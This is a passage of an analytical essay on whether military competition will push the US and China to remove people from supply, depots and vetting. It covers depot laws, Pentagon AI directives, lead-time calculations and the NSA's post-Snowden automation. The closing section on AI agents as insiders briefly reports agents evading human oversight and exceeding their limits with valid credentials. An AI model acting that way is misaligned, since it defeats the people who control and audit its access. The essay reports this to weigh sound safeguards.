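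Congress has loosened the limits before, raising the share of depot money that could go to contractors from 40% to 50% in 1997. It also ended two independent checks on the reports. Until 2006, Congress's audit office had to give its view on whether the department had complied with the 50% limit, and until December 2023 it had to review the reports on core capability. The department still reports the percentages and labor hours to Congress, but the law no longer requires an outside auditor to examine them each time, so using these laws to keep people in depots depends partly on the department's own count.

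### Targeting rules and supply rules

Responsibility for autonomous weapons has received far more official attention. The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before the armed forces field them. Designers must let trained operators switch functions on and off, and testers must try the weapons against an enemy who adapts.

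None of this applies to supply, because the directive expressly excludes unarmed platforms, even autonomous ones, and any autonomous system that isn't a weapon. It covers a guided missile that picks its own target, but not the driverless truck that carries the missile or the software that chooses which base receives it. An army could give a machine control over the missile's whole journey from factory to launcher without triggering a review under the directive.

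The exclusion makes some sense. A weapon can kill the wrong people in seconds, while a misdirected crate usually wastes money and time, and three senior officials could not review every new program for reordering washers. But the exclusion also covers the release of ammunition to units, and a commander whose shells went to another unit may lose people as surely as one whose weapon malfunctioned.

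The directive's statement of responsibility is broader than its rules for approval. It repeats ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. Under one of them, personnel remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. Another calls for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The directive applies these principles to weapons, but their wording isn't limited to weapons. For logistics, they would imply that somebody is responsible for an ordering system and can shut it down, but not that somebody approves each order.

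The 2023 directive may not last. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, requires the secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities." That standard could also fit a supply system, but the directive being updated is about weapons.

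Officials make the same distinction in public. On June 25, 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project in which AI agents scan intelligence and offer commanders courses of action. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision," according to MeriTalk. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, also reported that people would keep authority over targeting decisions. Stanley made no similar promise about decisions to buy, ship or repair, and DLA handles so many orders that a promise of human judgment in every one would be hard to keep.

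Officials' plans for logistics consist mostly of machinery. In October 2026 the acting secretary of the Army ordered new autonomous units, including units for sustainment, the military term for supply and support. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists resupply watercraft among the systems that the Army is to field faster, by fiscal year 2028. A boat without a crew can still have a responsible officer, and someone may still load it, choose its destination and answer for its cargo. But the directive on weapons wouldn't require any of that unless the boat were armed.

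Even the targeting promise is weaker than it sounds. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to anticipate systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The doctrine adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems." This applies the race argument to the decisions for which the demand for a responsible human is strongest. An official told Bloomberg in response that a human was always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI did not select or strike targets on its own. The two statements don't conflict, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine concerns what may come later. Still, it is hard to see why the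 need for accountability would limit automation more in supply, where fewer people demand accountability.

Congress may put part of the weapons policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026. The bill would require systems to let commanders "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force," and to have human supervision, a way to intervene, manual control as a fallback and records of how they chose targets. It would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. Liang found that the rest of the Senate text largely supports the Pentagon's wider use of generative AI and AI agents. Legislators could apply most of the weapons requirements to supply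 software, including records and a way to shut it off, because almost nothing on the list except the target data is specific to weapons.

### Jobs, votes and the Chinese party

The people who work in depots and supply offices also vote, and legislators protect their jobs for reasons that have little to do with accountability. Under section 2461 of the depot laws, the department may not transfer civilian work to a contractor without first holding a formal cost competition. Officials preparing the competition must consult the affected employees, or their union if they have one, at least once a month. Before the competition starts, the secretary must report to Congress how many jobs it could affect. If more than 50 civilians do the work, the report must also examine the likely economic effect on the local community. Depot towns therefore learn of a possible transfer in advance, and their representatives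 in Congress get figures they can use to argue against it.

Legislators sometimes act on such concerns. *Lawmakers move to block effort to privatize military commissaries* (Jowers, 2025) reported that the compromise defense bill of December 2025 included language to stop the Pentagon from privatizing its commissaries, the grocery stores for military families. Congress may well defend a depot that employs thousands too, but the commissary case is weak evidence of what it would do about robots in a government warehouse, because shoppers also had a stake in the commissaries and the fight was over private ownership.

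Automation can also avoid the procedure that gives unions and towns a chance to intervene. Section 2461 applies when work goes to a contractor. If a depot buys machines and doesn't replace mechanics who retire, it hasn't given work to a contractor, so the section requires no competition, monthly consultation or report on the effects on the town. The section does treat a modernized function as the same function if it provides essentially the same service, so the depot must still hold a competition before handing the automated line to a private firm. This requirement keeps the line in government hands but doesn't protect the mechanics whom the machines have replaced.

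Political support of this kind does more to protect jobs than human oversight. A union might accept software that places orders if its members keep their warehouse jobs, but it would resist a robot that replaced pickers, even if they had never approved an order. One provision in the Senate's draft bill comes closer to protecting human control. According to Liang, it would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills." If the Pentagon read "warfighter" broadly enough to include supply staff, the assessment could show whether the people expected to take over when software fails still know how to do the work. The provision wouldn't require the Pentagon to keep those people.

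The argument takes a different form in China, where the army answers to the Communist Party. The party depends on the army's loyalty, and control of fuel and ammunition determines which units can move and fight, so it might keep officers it can watch, promote and punish at each important store. But fear of disloyalty could also lead the party, like any ruler who distrusts his officers, to prefer machines. It would then have to trust a few administrators to run and repair the software instead of trusting many quartermasters, and one disloyal administrator could do more damage than one disloyal quartermaster. It is uncertain whether the party would see that as an improvement. Its concern for control over the army is a reason to keep some people it can punish, but not necessarily many, and not necessarily in the depots.

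### Waivers and bulk signatures

The main objection to this argument is that a government at war can set its own rules aside. Congress wrote the depot laws with that possibility in mind. Under section 2464, the secretary may open core depot work to contractors after deciding that national defense no longer requires the government to do it. The waiver takes effect only after Congress has had a report on it for 30 days of continuous session, not counting longer adjournments. Section 2466 is easier to waive in a crisis. The secretary has to decide that a waiver is necessary for national security and notify Congress of the reasons, but the U.S. Code imposes no waiting period. The secretary cannot delegate the decision, so the most senior official in the department is still responsible for it.

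These waivers let contractors do work that government employees would otherwise do, so they matter less to automation than they first appear to. A secretary who wanted to replace some mechanics with robots inside a government depot might not need a waiver, because the laws don't forbid it and so give human workers little protection even in peacetime.

Officials have also shown that they don't intend to wait for Congress on every point. Secretary Pete Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, and some of the powers he described for it may require legislation. A memorandum of November 30, 2026, sets December 31 as the date for conferring with Congress about them. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that if no legislation follows, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."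 Delegating powers the secretary already holds is lawful, and the memorandum doesn't propose to ignore any statute. But it suggests that when a law is slow to arrive, officials will look for what they can do under existing law, which already allows a great deal in supply automation.

Recent purchasing reforms reduce review even when there is no emergency. The defense act that President Trump signed in December 2025 raised the approval limit for sole-source awards, which are made without competition, from $10 million to $100 million, according to Mondaq's *FY26 NDAA*. Presumably fewer of these awards will now need a more senior official's approval. In September 2026 a Pentagon memorandum said that the department had to buy "faster, simpler, and more competitively." It would base audits on risk and replace some government reviews with certification by an independent accounting firm, according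 to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing* (2026), though parts of it still need new rules or legislation. A person would still sign the certification, but he or she would work for the accounting firm, and the department would have fewer staff who knew the supplier's books.

Rivalry can also tighten the rules. On July 20, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that makes it harder to waive the ban on certain materials from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. From January 2027, a supplier seeking a waiver will generally need a formal plan to remove the material on a strict timeline, with evidence that it searched exhaustively for a legal source. Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order On Defense Supply Chains, Critical Materials* (2026) says that the order also calls for more detailed vetting of suppliers, mostly through rules that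 officials have yet to write. Here, competition with China adds a review and slows some purchases. The race argument assumes that checks put a state at a disadvantage against its rivals, but a state may accept the delay when a check reduces its dependence on a rival. The order's stricter vetting still leaves open whether people or software would do the extra work.

The objection about bulk signatures is harder to answer than the one about waivers, because it applies even when officials follow every rule. Military organizations have long held commanders responsible for actions they never saw. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting privacy and civil liberties as AI spreads. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that it places accountability for AI within the military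 chain of command and not with outside regulators. Under that model, one general could answer for an automated supply system that made ten million decisions a year. The state would always know whom to punish, and it would meet the demand for a responsible person by keeping a single job.

How well that one general restrained the system would depend on what officials had to explain. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports on a memorandum that Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026, to get counter-drone equipment to units faster. Under the memorandum, every approval hurdle must have a responsible owner and a deadline. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to a task force, and a requester who hears nothing for 30 days must notify the secretary's front office. The memorandum doesn't change the rules for using the equipment, and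 it directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. Yet it makes refusing more work and more visible than approving, because an official who refuses must defend the decision in writing to superiors who want speed. If the Pentagon extended the same procedure to spare parts and ammunition, a named person would still be responsible for every decision but would have a reason to approve.

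## The argument that competition changes people's work without removing it

A state might keep people in its supply system because the system works better with them, even if no law required them and nobody cared who could be punished for mistakes. Supporters of this view accept that competition between states pushes armed forces to automate, but they expect people to move to supervision, repair and the cases that software handles badly.

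DLA's leaders hold roughly this view. The agency's *Director's Intent*, its guidance for fiscal year 2027, calls for fewer manual processes and for "anchoring human judgment where it is most important," but it doesn't list the decisions where human judgment matters most.

Bots have saved little labor at the agency so far. DLA says the bots saved 254,000 hours in fiscal year 2025, which at 2,000 hours a year is the work of about 127 people, or half a percent of its workforce. Supervisors may see more change than clerks, because DLA also planned to flatten its hierarchies and adjust the ratio of supervisors to staff in fiscal year 2026.

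### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgment

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, make the economic case for this view. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which raises the value of good data and clear judgment. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as how many pumps a squadron will need next year. Judgment means deciding how much each outcome is worth, such as whether a grounded tanker matters more than a grounded transport.

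Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, expect easier prediction to create more decisions for people to make. They compare this to bread and butter, since people who buy more bread when its price falls also want more butter. They say that earlier military technology usually moved human labor to other tasks instead of eliminating it. Guided weapons, for example, let smaller forces hit their targets but required more complex command.

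Their argument is weakest for logistics, by their own account. They sort tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether people can define the goal in advance. In the 2020 paper, they put logistics and administration in the category where both are true, and they expect full automation to be most likely there. The table shows their four categories with invented examples from supply.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
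|---|---|---|
| **Goal easy to define** | Automation advantage: reordering washers in peacetime | Automation risk: forecasting demand for pumps after an enemy bombs a port |
| **Goal hard to define** | Human-machine teaming: choosing which aircraft to repair first | Human advantage: dividing scarce missiles between allies in a new war |

When the goal is easy to define, a person can make a judgment once and software can apply it thousands of times. A contracting officer does this by signing a long-term contract for pumps. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that applying judgment this way encourages organizations to concentrate decisions at the top, so judgment could become more valuable while fewer people exercise it. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, an economics paper by Goldfarb, Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans excerpted by The Living Library, similarly argues that in complex environments,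 the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgment depends heavily on whether it makes automated decisions possible.

War can make a supply task less suitable for automation. Goldfarb and Lindsay consider logistics suitable for automation because peacetime bureaucracy has given it structure, but they expect poor data and hard judgments to be most common during military operations. They also expect an enemy to poison data or change the problem once software has become good at solving it. An ordering system trained on ten years of peacetime demand might work well until an enemy destroyed the warehouse that supplied most of its data.

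Shortages make the goal harder to define too. NOTUS reported that in 2026 Washington warned Japan that its Tomahawk missiles might arrive late because US forces had fired so many at Iran. Software could estimate how many missiles each country would need, but someone still has to decide how much Japan's confidence in the United States is worth. However, decisions like this are rare enough that a few dozen senior officials could make them while software ordered everything else.

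Part of the argument is also true by definition. If judgment means deciding what outcomes are worth, an automated supply system will always need its owners' judgment. But one general who sets the system's goals once a year would meet that need. The argument gives a good reason to expect people to remain at the top of a supply system and to handle its unusual cases, but a much weaker reason to expect them to remain in the purchasing office.

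### How quickly armed forces can adopt automation

Another reason to expect people to stay is that armed forces find it hard to reorganize. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organization has to change to use it. A rich force can buy the equipment and still fail to benefit, because using it well would mean retraining officers or breaking up units with influential supporters. A depot might buy repair robots in a year and then spend ten years rewriting its technical orders, retraining mechanics and persuading inspectors to trust the results.

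This weakens the race argument's premise that no state can safely abstain. If a rival needs twenty years to turn automation into faster supply, a state that keeps its checks has time to watch and copy what works. But the theory is mainly about which states adopt an innovation and how soon, so it doesn't show that people will stay for good. It could even imply that their removal is more likely in some places, because a new factory has no old workforce to reorganize and its owner may find it easier to design it to run without people.

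Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, sees the rivalry between the United States and China as a competition to adopt AI. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he noted that AI made up roughly 1% of the US defense budget, which seems too small a share for an arms race in spending. He said that working out the best uses of a technology matters more than having it first. On this view, a state could fall behind by removing people carelessly as well as by keeping too many.

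Scharre also gives the race argument some support. He worries that armed forces could end up in an arms race in speed. He expects this to take decades and thinks battlefield results will settle it. His main examples are missile defenses and drone swarms, where a person may have only seconds to respond. The pressure for speed should be weaker in a factory that waits six months for a casting.

### Engineers in place of drivers

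Machines that replace drivers and warehouse workers need people to maintain them. In *The Consequences of Transformed Logistics* (2020), David Beaumont, who writes about Australian military logistics, predicts an "age of the engineer" for this reason. He points out that engines and aircraft made armies more dependent on mechanics and fuel specialists, and that computers did little to stop the growth of support staff. He describes the autonomous battlefield machines of the time as brittle, prone to breaking down and mostly unable to maintain themselves. Bases and firms far behind the front would do much of the work of sustaining them.

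In contrast, Defense.info's companion article *Logistics and Autonomous Systems* (2020) says that information systems have reduced the number of logisticians needed behind computers, and suggests that automation could help eliminate the large logistics presence in a war zone. Both articles can be right if armed forces lose clerks and drivers in some places and hire technicians in others, but they may not hire as many people as they lose.

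Suppose an army has 100 trucks with two drivers each, and driverless trucks need one technician for every four vehicles. The army replaces 200 drivers with 25 technicians. It would need 800 trucks to employ 200 technicians. Automation therefore preserves total employment only if the machines need many technicians or the army buys many more machines. Beaumont's description of brittle machines supports the first possibility, but it is six years old, and better machines would weaken that support. He also considers disposable robots, which would need few repairers, but he thinks they will remain unrealistic until they are much cheaper to make.

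Hiring technicians also does not preserve the drivers' control over what the trucks carry. Technicians could still walk out, but they normally have no authority over the cargo, and there is no longer a driver who might question an odd delivery.

### How much time human checks take

The race argument also depends on human checks taking enough time to matter. If checks take up a share *f* of the lead time, removing them all makes delivery at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, because the other steps still take up 1 − *f* of the original time. For example, if reviews take 90 days of a 900-day lead time, *f* is 10%, and removing them all makes delivery 1.11 times as fast.

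Most of DLA's orders go out within a day, so they have hardly any administrative time left to cut. Manual purchases are slower. *Process discipline, metrics alignment strengthens readiness at DLA Weapons Support* (Skelton, 2026) reported that one aviation parts division had reduced the average age of its purchase requests from 167 days to 120, the lowest in ten years.

Some weapon parts take two to five years to deliver, according to an estimate that MeriTalk reported. Removing 120 days of human review would make their delivery 1.07 to 1.20 times as fast.

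The full wait could be longer than 120 days, because that figure is the average age of requests that are still open. If requests arrived steadily and each took equally long, the average open request would be halfway through, and the full wait would be 240 days. The table shows both figures, but it gives only a rough idea of the scale because it combines one division's requests with a range for the agency's slowest parts.

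| Time spent on review | Total lead time | Share *f* | Greatest possible gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 5 years | 7% | 1.07 times |
| 120 days | 2 years | 16% | 1.20 times |
| 240 days | 5 years | 13% | 1.15 times |
| 240 days | 2 years | 33% | 1.49 times |

In another respect, these figures overstate the gain, because administrative time includes correcting technical data and waiting for suppliers' quotes, and software would still have to wait for those quotes.

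Production time also includes human checks, however. *New DLA guidance outlines steps for reducing production lead time* (Reece, 2019) described four parts of production lead time: administration after the award, manufacturing, testing and inspection, and acceptance of the delivery. First-article testing, which verifies a part's design and manufacturing process, could take three to 18 months. DLA's acquisition programs chief said people were reluctant to accept how much of the delay the government caused. If a part with a five-year lead time needed 18 months of such testing and 120 days of purchasing review, the two would make up about 37% of that time. Removing both would make delivery almost 1.6 times as fast.

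But a first-article test produces evidence that the part works, so the time it takes isn't just a wait for someone's approval. A machine might need as many months to run it. Skipping the test would save that time but leave it unknown whether the pump would fail in flight. DLA responded in 2019 by encouraging its quality specialists to challenge tests that a part didn't need, which took more human judgment.

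Older figures confirm that paperwork can lengthen lead times. GAO's *Defense Supply* (1994) cited an Army purchase of three years' worth of vehicle roadwheels that cut the lead time by 13 months, seven of them administrative. People still approved the purchase, but only once, for a larger quantity. In 2007, GAO attributed faster progress on lead times between 1994 and 2002 partly to simpler administration and closer relationships with suppliers. It also credited oversight by senior Pentagon officials and criticized their later neglect of lead-time goals.

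A state can also get most of the gain from dropping a review by speeding it up instead. In the 900-day example, cutting the review from 90 days to nine makes delivery 1.10 times as fast, compared with 1.11 times if the state drops the review. The aviation parts division took this approach, cutting internal meetings and reviews by 75%. That may have removed some useful checks, but people still handled the purchases. One contracting team lead reviewed and funded more than 500 contracts in six months, or about four per working day, which leaves time to read each one. DLA has also tried assigning buyers to suppliers they already know, so that one call can settle several orders, and says this reduces administrative lead time.

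### Why missiles take so long to replace

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 used up missiles faster than industry could replace them, which gave the Pentagon a strong motive to find out what slows production. Officials' remedies show what they thought the problem was. According to NOTUS, they worried about the slow pace and high cost of manufacturing, asked carmakers for help and planned to use multiyear orders to persuade defense firms to expand. Defense Daily's *Army's FY '27 Budget Backs Munitions Boost Frameworks* describes agreements to raise output over several years, with penalties for contractors who fall behind.

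A firm has little reason to build a production line for orders that may stop next year. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base* gives the example of Lockheed Martin, which cited rising demand as a reason for investing in production of an advanced Patriot missile. Removing an inspector from the end of the line would do little to make future orders more certain.

The Pentagon's spending plans suggest the same thing. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* requests about $113 billion for the defense industrial base, including $48.7 billion for critical minerals. Other money would go toward castings, forgings, microelectronics and the smaller suppliers behind missile makers. Modernizing acquisition would get $1.9 billion, or less than 2% of the total. This comparison is only suggestive, because abolishing a review costs much less than opening a mine.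 In March 2026, the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Opening Statement (As Prepared)* called the department's bureaucracy potentially "paralyzing" and also stressed the value of multiyear purchases.

Many of the human decisions that slow missile production are political. The Pentagon wanted to increase missile procurement funding by 188%, and the plan relied on Congress passing a difficult budget bill. A manufacturer waiting for that vote is waiting for human approval, and software could remove the wait only if Congress gave up some of its control over spending. A government with a weaker legislature could commit the money sooner without automating anything, so its advantage would not be evidence for the race argument.

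The same war illustrates the risk of treating speed as an end in itself, although the example comes from targeting. With help from AI, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day and 13,000 in about a month. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says that leaders confused speed and scale with victory. Choosing targets faster can also use up missiles faster, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to make new ones.

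### How faster production could revive the race argument

Supporters of the race argument can reply that AI may shorten the other steps too, which would make the review a larger share of the lead time. If better design software, automated testing and robotic machining cut the remaining 810 days in the earlier example to 90, the 90-day review would take up half the lead time, and removing it would double the speed.

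A small case shows that delivery times can be cut sharply. The US Air Force faced a one-year wait for a wrench used to make Minuteman III nuclear missiles safe to work on. DLA reported that a small firm redesigned the tool and delivered new ones in 60 days. If such an order first had to pass a 90-day review, the review would take 60% of the total time, and dropping it would make delivery 2.5 times as fast. Cutting the review to nine days would make delivery about 2.2 times as fast, so a quick human review would still keep most of the gain. People at the firm did the redesign, and a single wrench is poor evidence that AI could redesign and deliver a whole missile that quickly.

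The race argument is stronger for transport under fire, as it was for parts already in a warehouse. Suppose a drone can carry ammunition to a unit in 10 minutes, but an officer takes 20 minutes to approve the flight. Removing the approval would cut the wait by two-thirds, compared with less than 8% for a truck that needs four hours. An army could also save the time by approving a set of drone flights in advance, but the officer would then be unable to judge conditions at takeoff.

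### Forklifts with remote operators

In *What Autonomous Forklifts Have to Do with Surviving a Contested Battlefield* (2026), Matt Waller, a professor of supply chain management, proposes a way to speed up supply under fire while keeping people involved. He imagines sixty soldiers running forklifts at a forward supply site that has stayed in one place for 14 hours. The enemy has been watching for the last four hours. The soldiers need six more to finish, and every extra hour makes an attack more likely.

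In Waller's proposal, the forklifts handle routine moves on their own. When one meets an obstruction or an awkward load, it hands control to a remote operator, who solves the problem and returns it to automatic mode. Someone on site can take manual control in the most difficult cases. Waller says the main benefit is saving time, not labor.

The design works because one forklift can wait for a person while the others keep moving. Suppose that 20 forklifts make 2,000 moves in 20 hours, and that 5% of the moves need an operator for three minutes. These moves take five hours of human work, but each forklift stops for only 15 minutes on average. If an operator is always free, removing the human judgment would speed up the site by only about 1%. A check that halts a whole convoy delays far more work than one that halts a single pallet, so an army that wants both speed and oversight has a good reason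 to design checks that hold up one machine at a time.

Most of the people at the site would still lose their old jobs. Waller suggests sharing remote operators among sites so that each needs fewer in reserve. If ten sites each needed four operators on average, with a standard deviation of two, staffing each for two standard deviations above average would take 80 people. A shared pool could offer similar protection with about 53 if the sites got busy at different times. In a major offensive, they might all get busy at once, and the pool would be too small.

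Waller describes a concept and reports no battlefield trial. The radio link to the operators is an obvious target for jamming. If the link fails, he wants the forklifts to continue their assigned tasks, because stopping would leave the site exposed for longer. The operators would be unable to intervene until the link returned. That may be a reasonable risk for moving pallets across a yard, but if an army used the same rule for releasing ammunition to units, an enemy could remove the human check by jamming the link.

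## Whether security vetting protects human jobs or hastens their removal

Security vetting could either protect human jobs in defense supply or help to end them. A soldier who steers supply forklifts by remote control, for example, may learn where a unit's ammunition is going, so the government uses vetting to decide whether to trust that soldier. An investigator can look into a mechanic's debts and foreign contacts, but there is no comparable investigation for an AI system, which is a reason to keep the mechanic. But a government might prefer a machine because vetting takes months and any vetted worker might still turn out to be an insider threat, someone with authorized access who steals, leaks or sabotages.

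### Clearances for workers and firms

A security clearance is a government's finding, after investigation, that a person may have access to secret material. More than four million people working for the US government hold one, as a GAO official testified in the Subcommittee on Government Operations' *Hearing Wrap Up*.

The main rule for private firms is the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2024), Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under this rule, a firm must be found eligible for access to classified information, often called having a facility clearance, and each employee who will see such information needs a clearance too. The rule also covers foreign ownership, control or influence. A machine shop that makes unclassified pumps generally needs neither clearance, so vetting affects only part of the supply system.

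People with security clearances used to face a new investigation every few years. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most government background investigations, ended these periodic reinvestigations in June 2026, with a few exceptions. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) says DCSA will enroll people in continuous vetting instead. Software continually checks records and alerts security staff, who decide how to respond. About 984,000 of the people enrolled work in industry, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers.

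Nuclear work has stricter programs. For example, the Energy Department's Human Reliability Program requires people in certain jobs involving nuclear weapons or materials to undergo yearly medical and supervisory reviews and random drug and alcohol tests. An investigation that looked only for disloyalty would miss a loyal technician who was ill, exhausted or drunk.

### How long it takes to replace a cleared worker

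ClearanceJobs reported DCSA's latest average times for contractor employees seeking their first clearance, in days:

| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |

These averages cover all cases, whereas DCSA used to report only the fastest 90%, so comparing them with older figures would exaggerate any slowdown. GAO did find that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance rose from fiscal year 2022 to 2025. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reports that investigations for high-risk positions have since become faster, averaging 82 days in the quarter to June 2026, down from 108 the quarter before but still above the goal of 45.

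The backlog is harder to measure because the council's reports give different figures. Its main report puts the backlog at 121,000 cases in the same quarter, down from 259,000 seven quarters earlier. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives more than 152,000, up from 98,000 in January. Part of that rise came from continuous vetting, as cases opened to follow up its alerts tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. Software was finding possible problems faster than people could resolve them. Jamison's *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (2026) reports that contractors have asked DCSA for data on how it handles these alerts.

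The council estimates that about 80% of people start work on a preliminary decision, before the full process is finished, though only about half of agencies supplied data for the estimate. The preliminary decision is based on forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks, and recently took about 24 days for high-risk positions. Permission to start work doesn't necessarily include access to secret material.

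Suppose a plant has 100 jobs that require a Top Secret clearance, and ten workers leave each year. If every replacement waits 243 days, about 6.7 jobs will be empty at any time (10 × 243/365). If 80% of the replacements can do useful work after 24 days, the number falls to about 1.9. Neither figure seems high enough to justify building a robotic plant. The wait matters more in a war, when the plant might need 100 extra workers at once. But a new production line can easily take more than eight months to build, and the firm can get its workers cleared in the meantime.

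The evidence for long clearance delays is better than the evidence for a damaging shortage of cleared workers. ClearanceJobs describes industry as "competing aggressively for cleared talent," but it gives no count of unfilled jobs, and its business is recruiting these workers. Automation doesn't entirely remove the wait for clearances, because technicians who install and repair machines on a classified line need them too.

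A government can instead automate the vetting. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official as saying the agency was trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and then pass the results to a human. Another service, eVetting, goes further and decides the less complex cases without a manual review. By June 2026, 39 of a planned 68 agencies were using it. Yet automated vetting could keep more people in depots and factories, since faster clearances make workers easier to replace with other workers.

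### The NSA's plan to cut its administrators

Even if clearances were instant, insiders would still pose a risk. The US National Security Agency (NSA) gave this risk as a reason to automate in 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked its secrets to the press. Snowden, a contractor, was one of about 1,000 system administrators who helped run the agency's networks. That August the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said it was "reducing our system administrators by about 90 percent," according to The Fiscal Times' *NSA Replaces IT Admins with New Computer Codes* (2013). He argued that machines could probably do better at some tasks the agency had given to people, such as transferring data and securing networks. The NSA said its automation plans predated the leaks, but that the leaks had sped them up.

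Such a cut makes a leak less likely but may not reduce the expected loss. If each administrator has a 1-in-10,000 chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 9.5% with 1,000 administrators and about 1% with 100. But the 100 who remain may have to cover everything the 1,000 did. If each of them can reach ten times as much, a leak could be ten times as large, and the expected loss stays the same. In *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2013) doubted that the agency could automate so much of the job. He pointed out that computer systems need trusted people to administer them, and predicted that an agency with so many computers would still need thousands of administrators.

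The agency's later record gives Schneier some support. In 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven of the 40 security measures that the NSA had begun after the leaks. The NSA had at least partly carried out four of them, but it had failed to reduce the number of privileged users, who have more access to its systems than normal work requires. It withdrew some users' privileges and made them reapply, but the number of privileged users kept rising afterward. It also failed to reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media, though it had reported both measures as complete.

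The NSA couldn't document how many privileged users it had before or after the purge, and it had tracked them in a spreadsheet it no longer had. One measure it partly carried out, a two-person rule for entering data centers, required more people.

The audit doesn't show what became of Alexander's announced 90% cut in system administrators, because it covered privileged users, a broader group, and the government blacked out the figures before releasing the report. The auditors also blamed the lack of a proper plan, so the failure doesn't prove that automation was impossible. But the case is strong evidence that an agency can have a powerful security motive to remove people, announce that it is doing so, and still end up with more people with sensitive access.

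AI agents can do administrative work that the software of 2013 could not, so a similar plan might replace more administrators today, and their access would pass to the agents.

### AI agents as insiders

A background investigation uses a person's past to predict how that person will behave. This works to some extent because people change slowly and have something to lose. An AI agent has no finances or family to investigate, and its developer can replace the underlying model overnight. After such a change, the agent's good record is weaker evidence of how it will behave.

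In some respects, though, officials can learn more about an agent than about a person. They can put the same agent through 10,000 simulated purchases, including attempts to trick it, and record every step. No investigator can examine a clerk this way. Officials can also limit the agent's access to a single database for ten minutes. The fact that only people can get a clearance therefore doesn't show that they are safer. Testing an agent resembles the nuclear reliability programs more than an ordinary clearance, because officials are checking whether the agent will perform properly, not whether it is loyal.

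Tests still have to predict behavior outside the test, and events in 2026 gave reasons to doubt that they do. In October, Lawrence (2026) noted in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that AI had evaded human oversight in several high-profile incidents over a few months. An agent that exceeds its limits while it has valid credentials creates the same danger as a disloyal employee, even without a grievance or bribe. These incidents support keeping a person at the points where an agent could release ammunition or change who has access to a system. They don't show that agents are worse insiders than people, because that would require knowing how often each goes wrong with the same amount of work and access. People go wrong too. In August 2016, the month of the report on the NSA audit, prosecutors charged another contractor, Harold Martin, with taking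 home 50 terabytes of confidential data, according to Infowarrior's *Post-Snowden Efforts to Secure N.S.A. Data Fell Short, Report Says*.

An agent can also cause a breach without misbehaving. In August 2025, attackers stole the access tokens of Drift, an AI sales agent connected to its customers' databases, and used them to take data from more than 700 organizations. Kovalsky uses the case in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* to show the danger of giving an agent more access than its task requires. Vetting would not have helped, because the agent itself did nothing wrong, but narrower access would have limited the damage.

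AI agents also weaken a standard defense against insiders, the rule that two people must act together. If two officials each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of approving a theft and decide independently, the chance that both approve it is one in a million. Two copies of the same model may be deceived by the same false document, so the chance that both approve could stay close to 1 in 1,000. An army that wants the protection of a second approver therefore has a reason to use a person, or at least a very different system.

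### What an agent may reach

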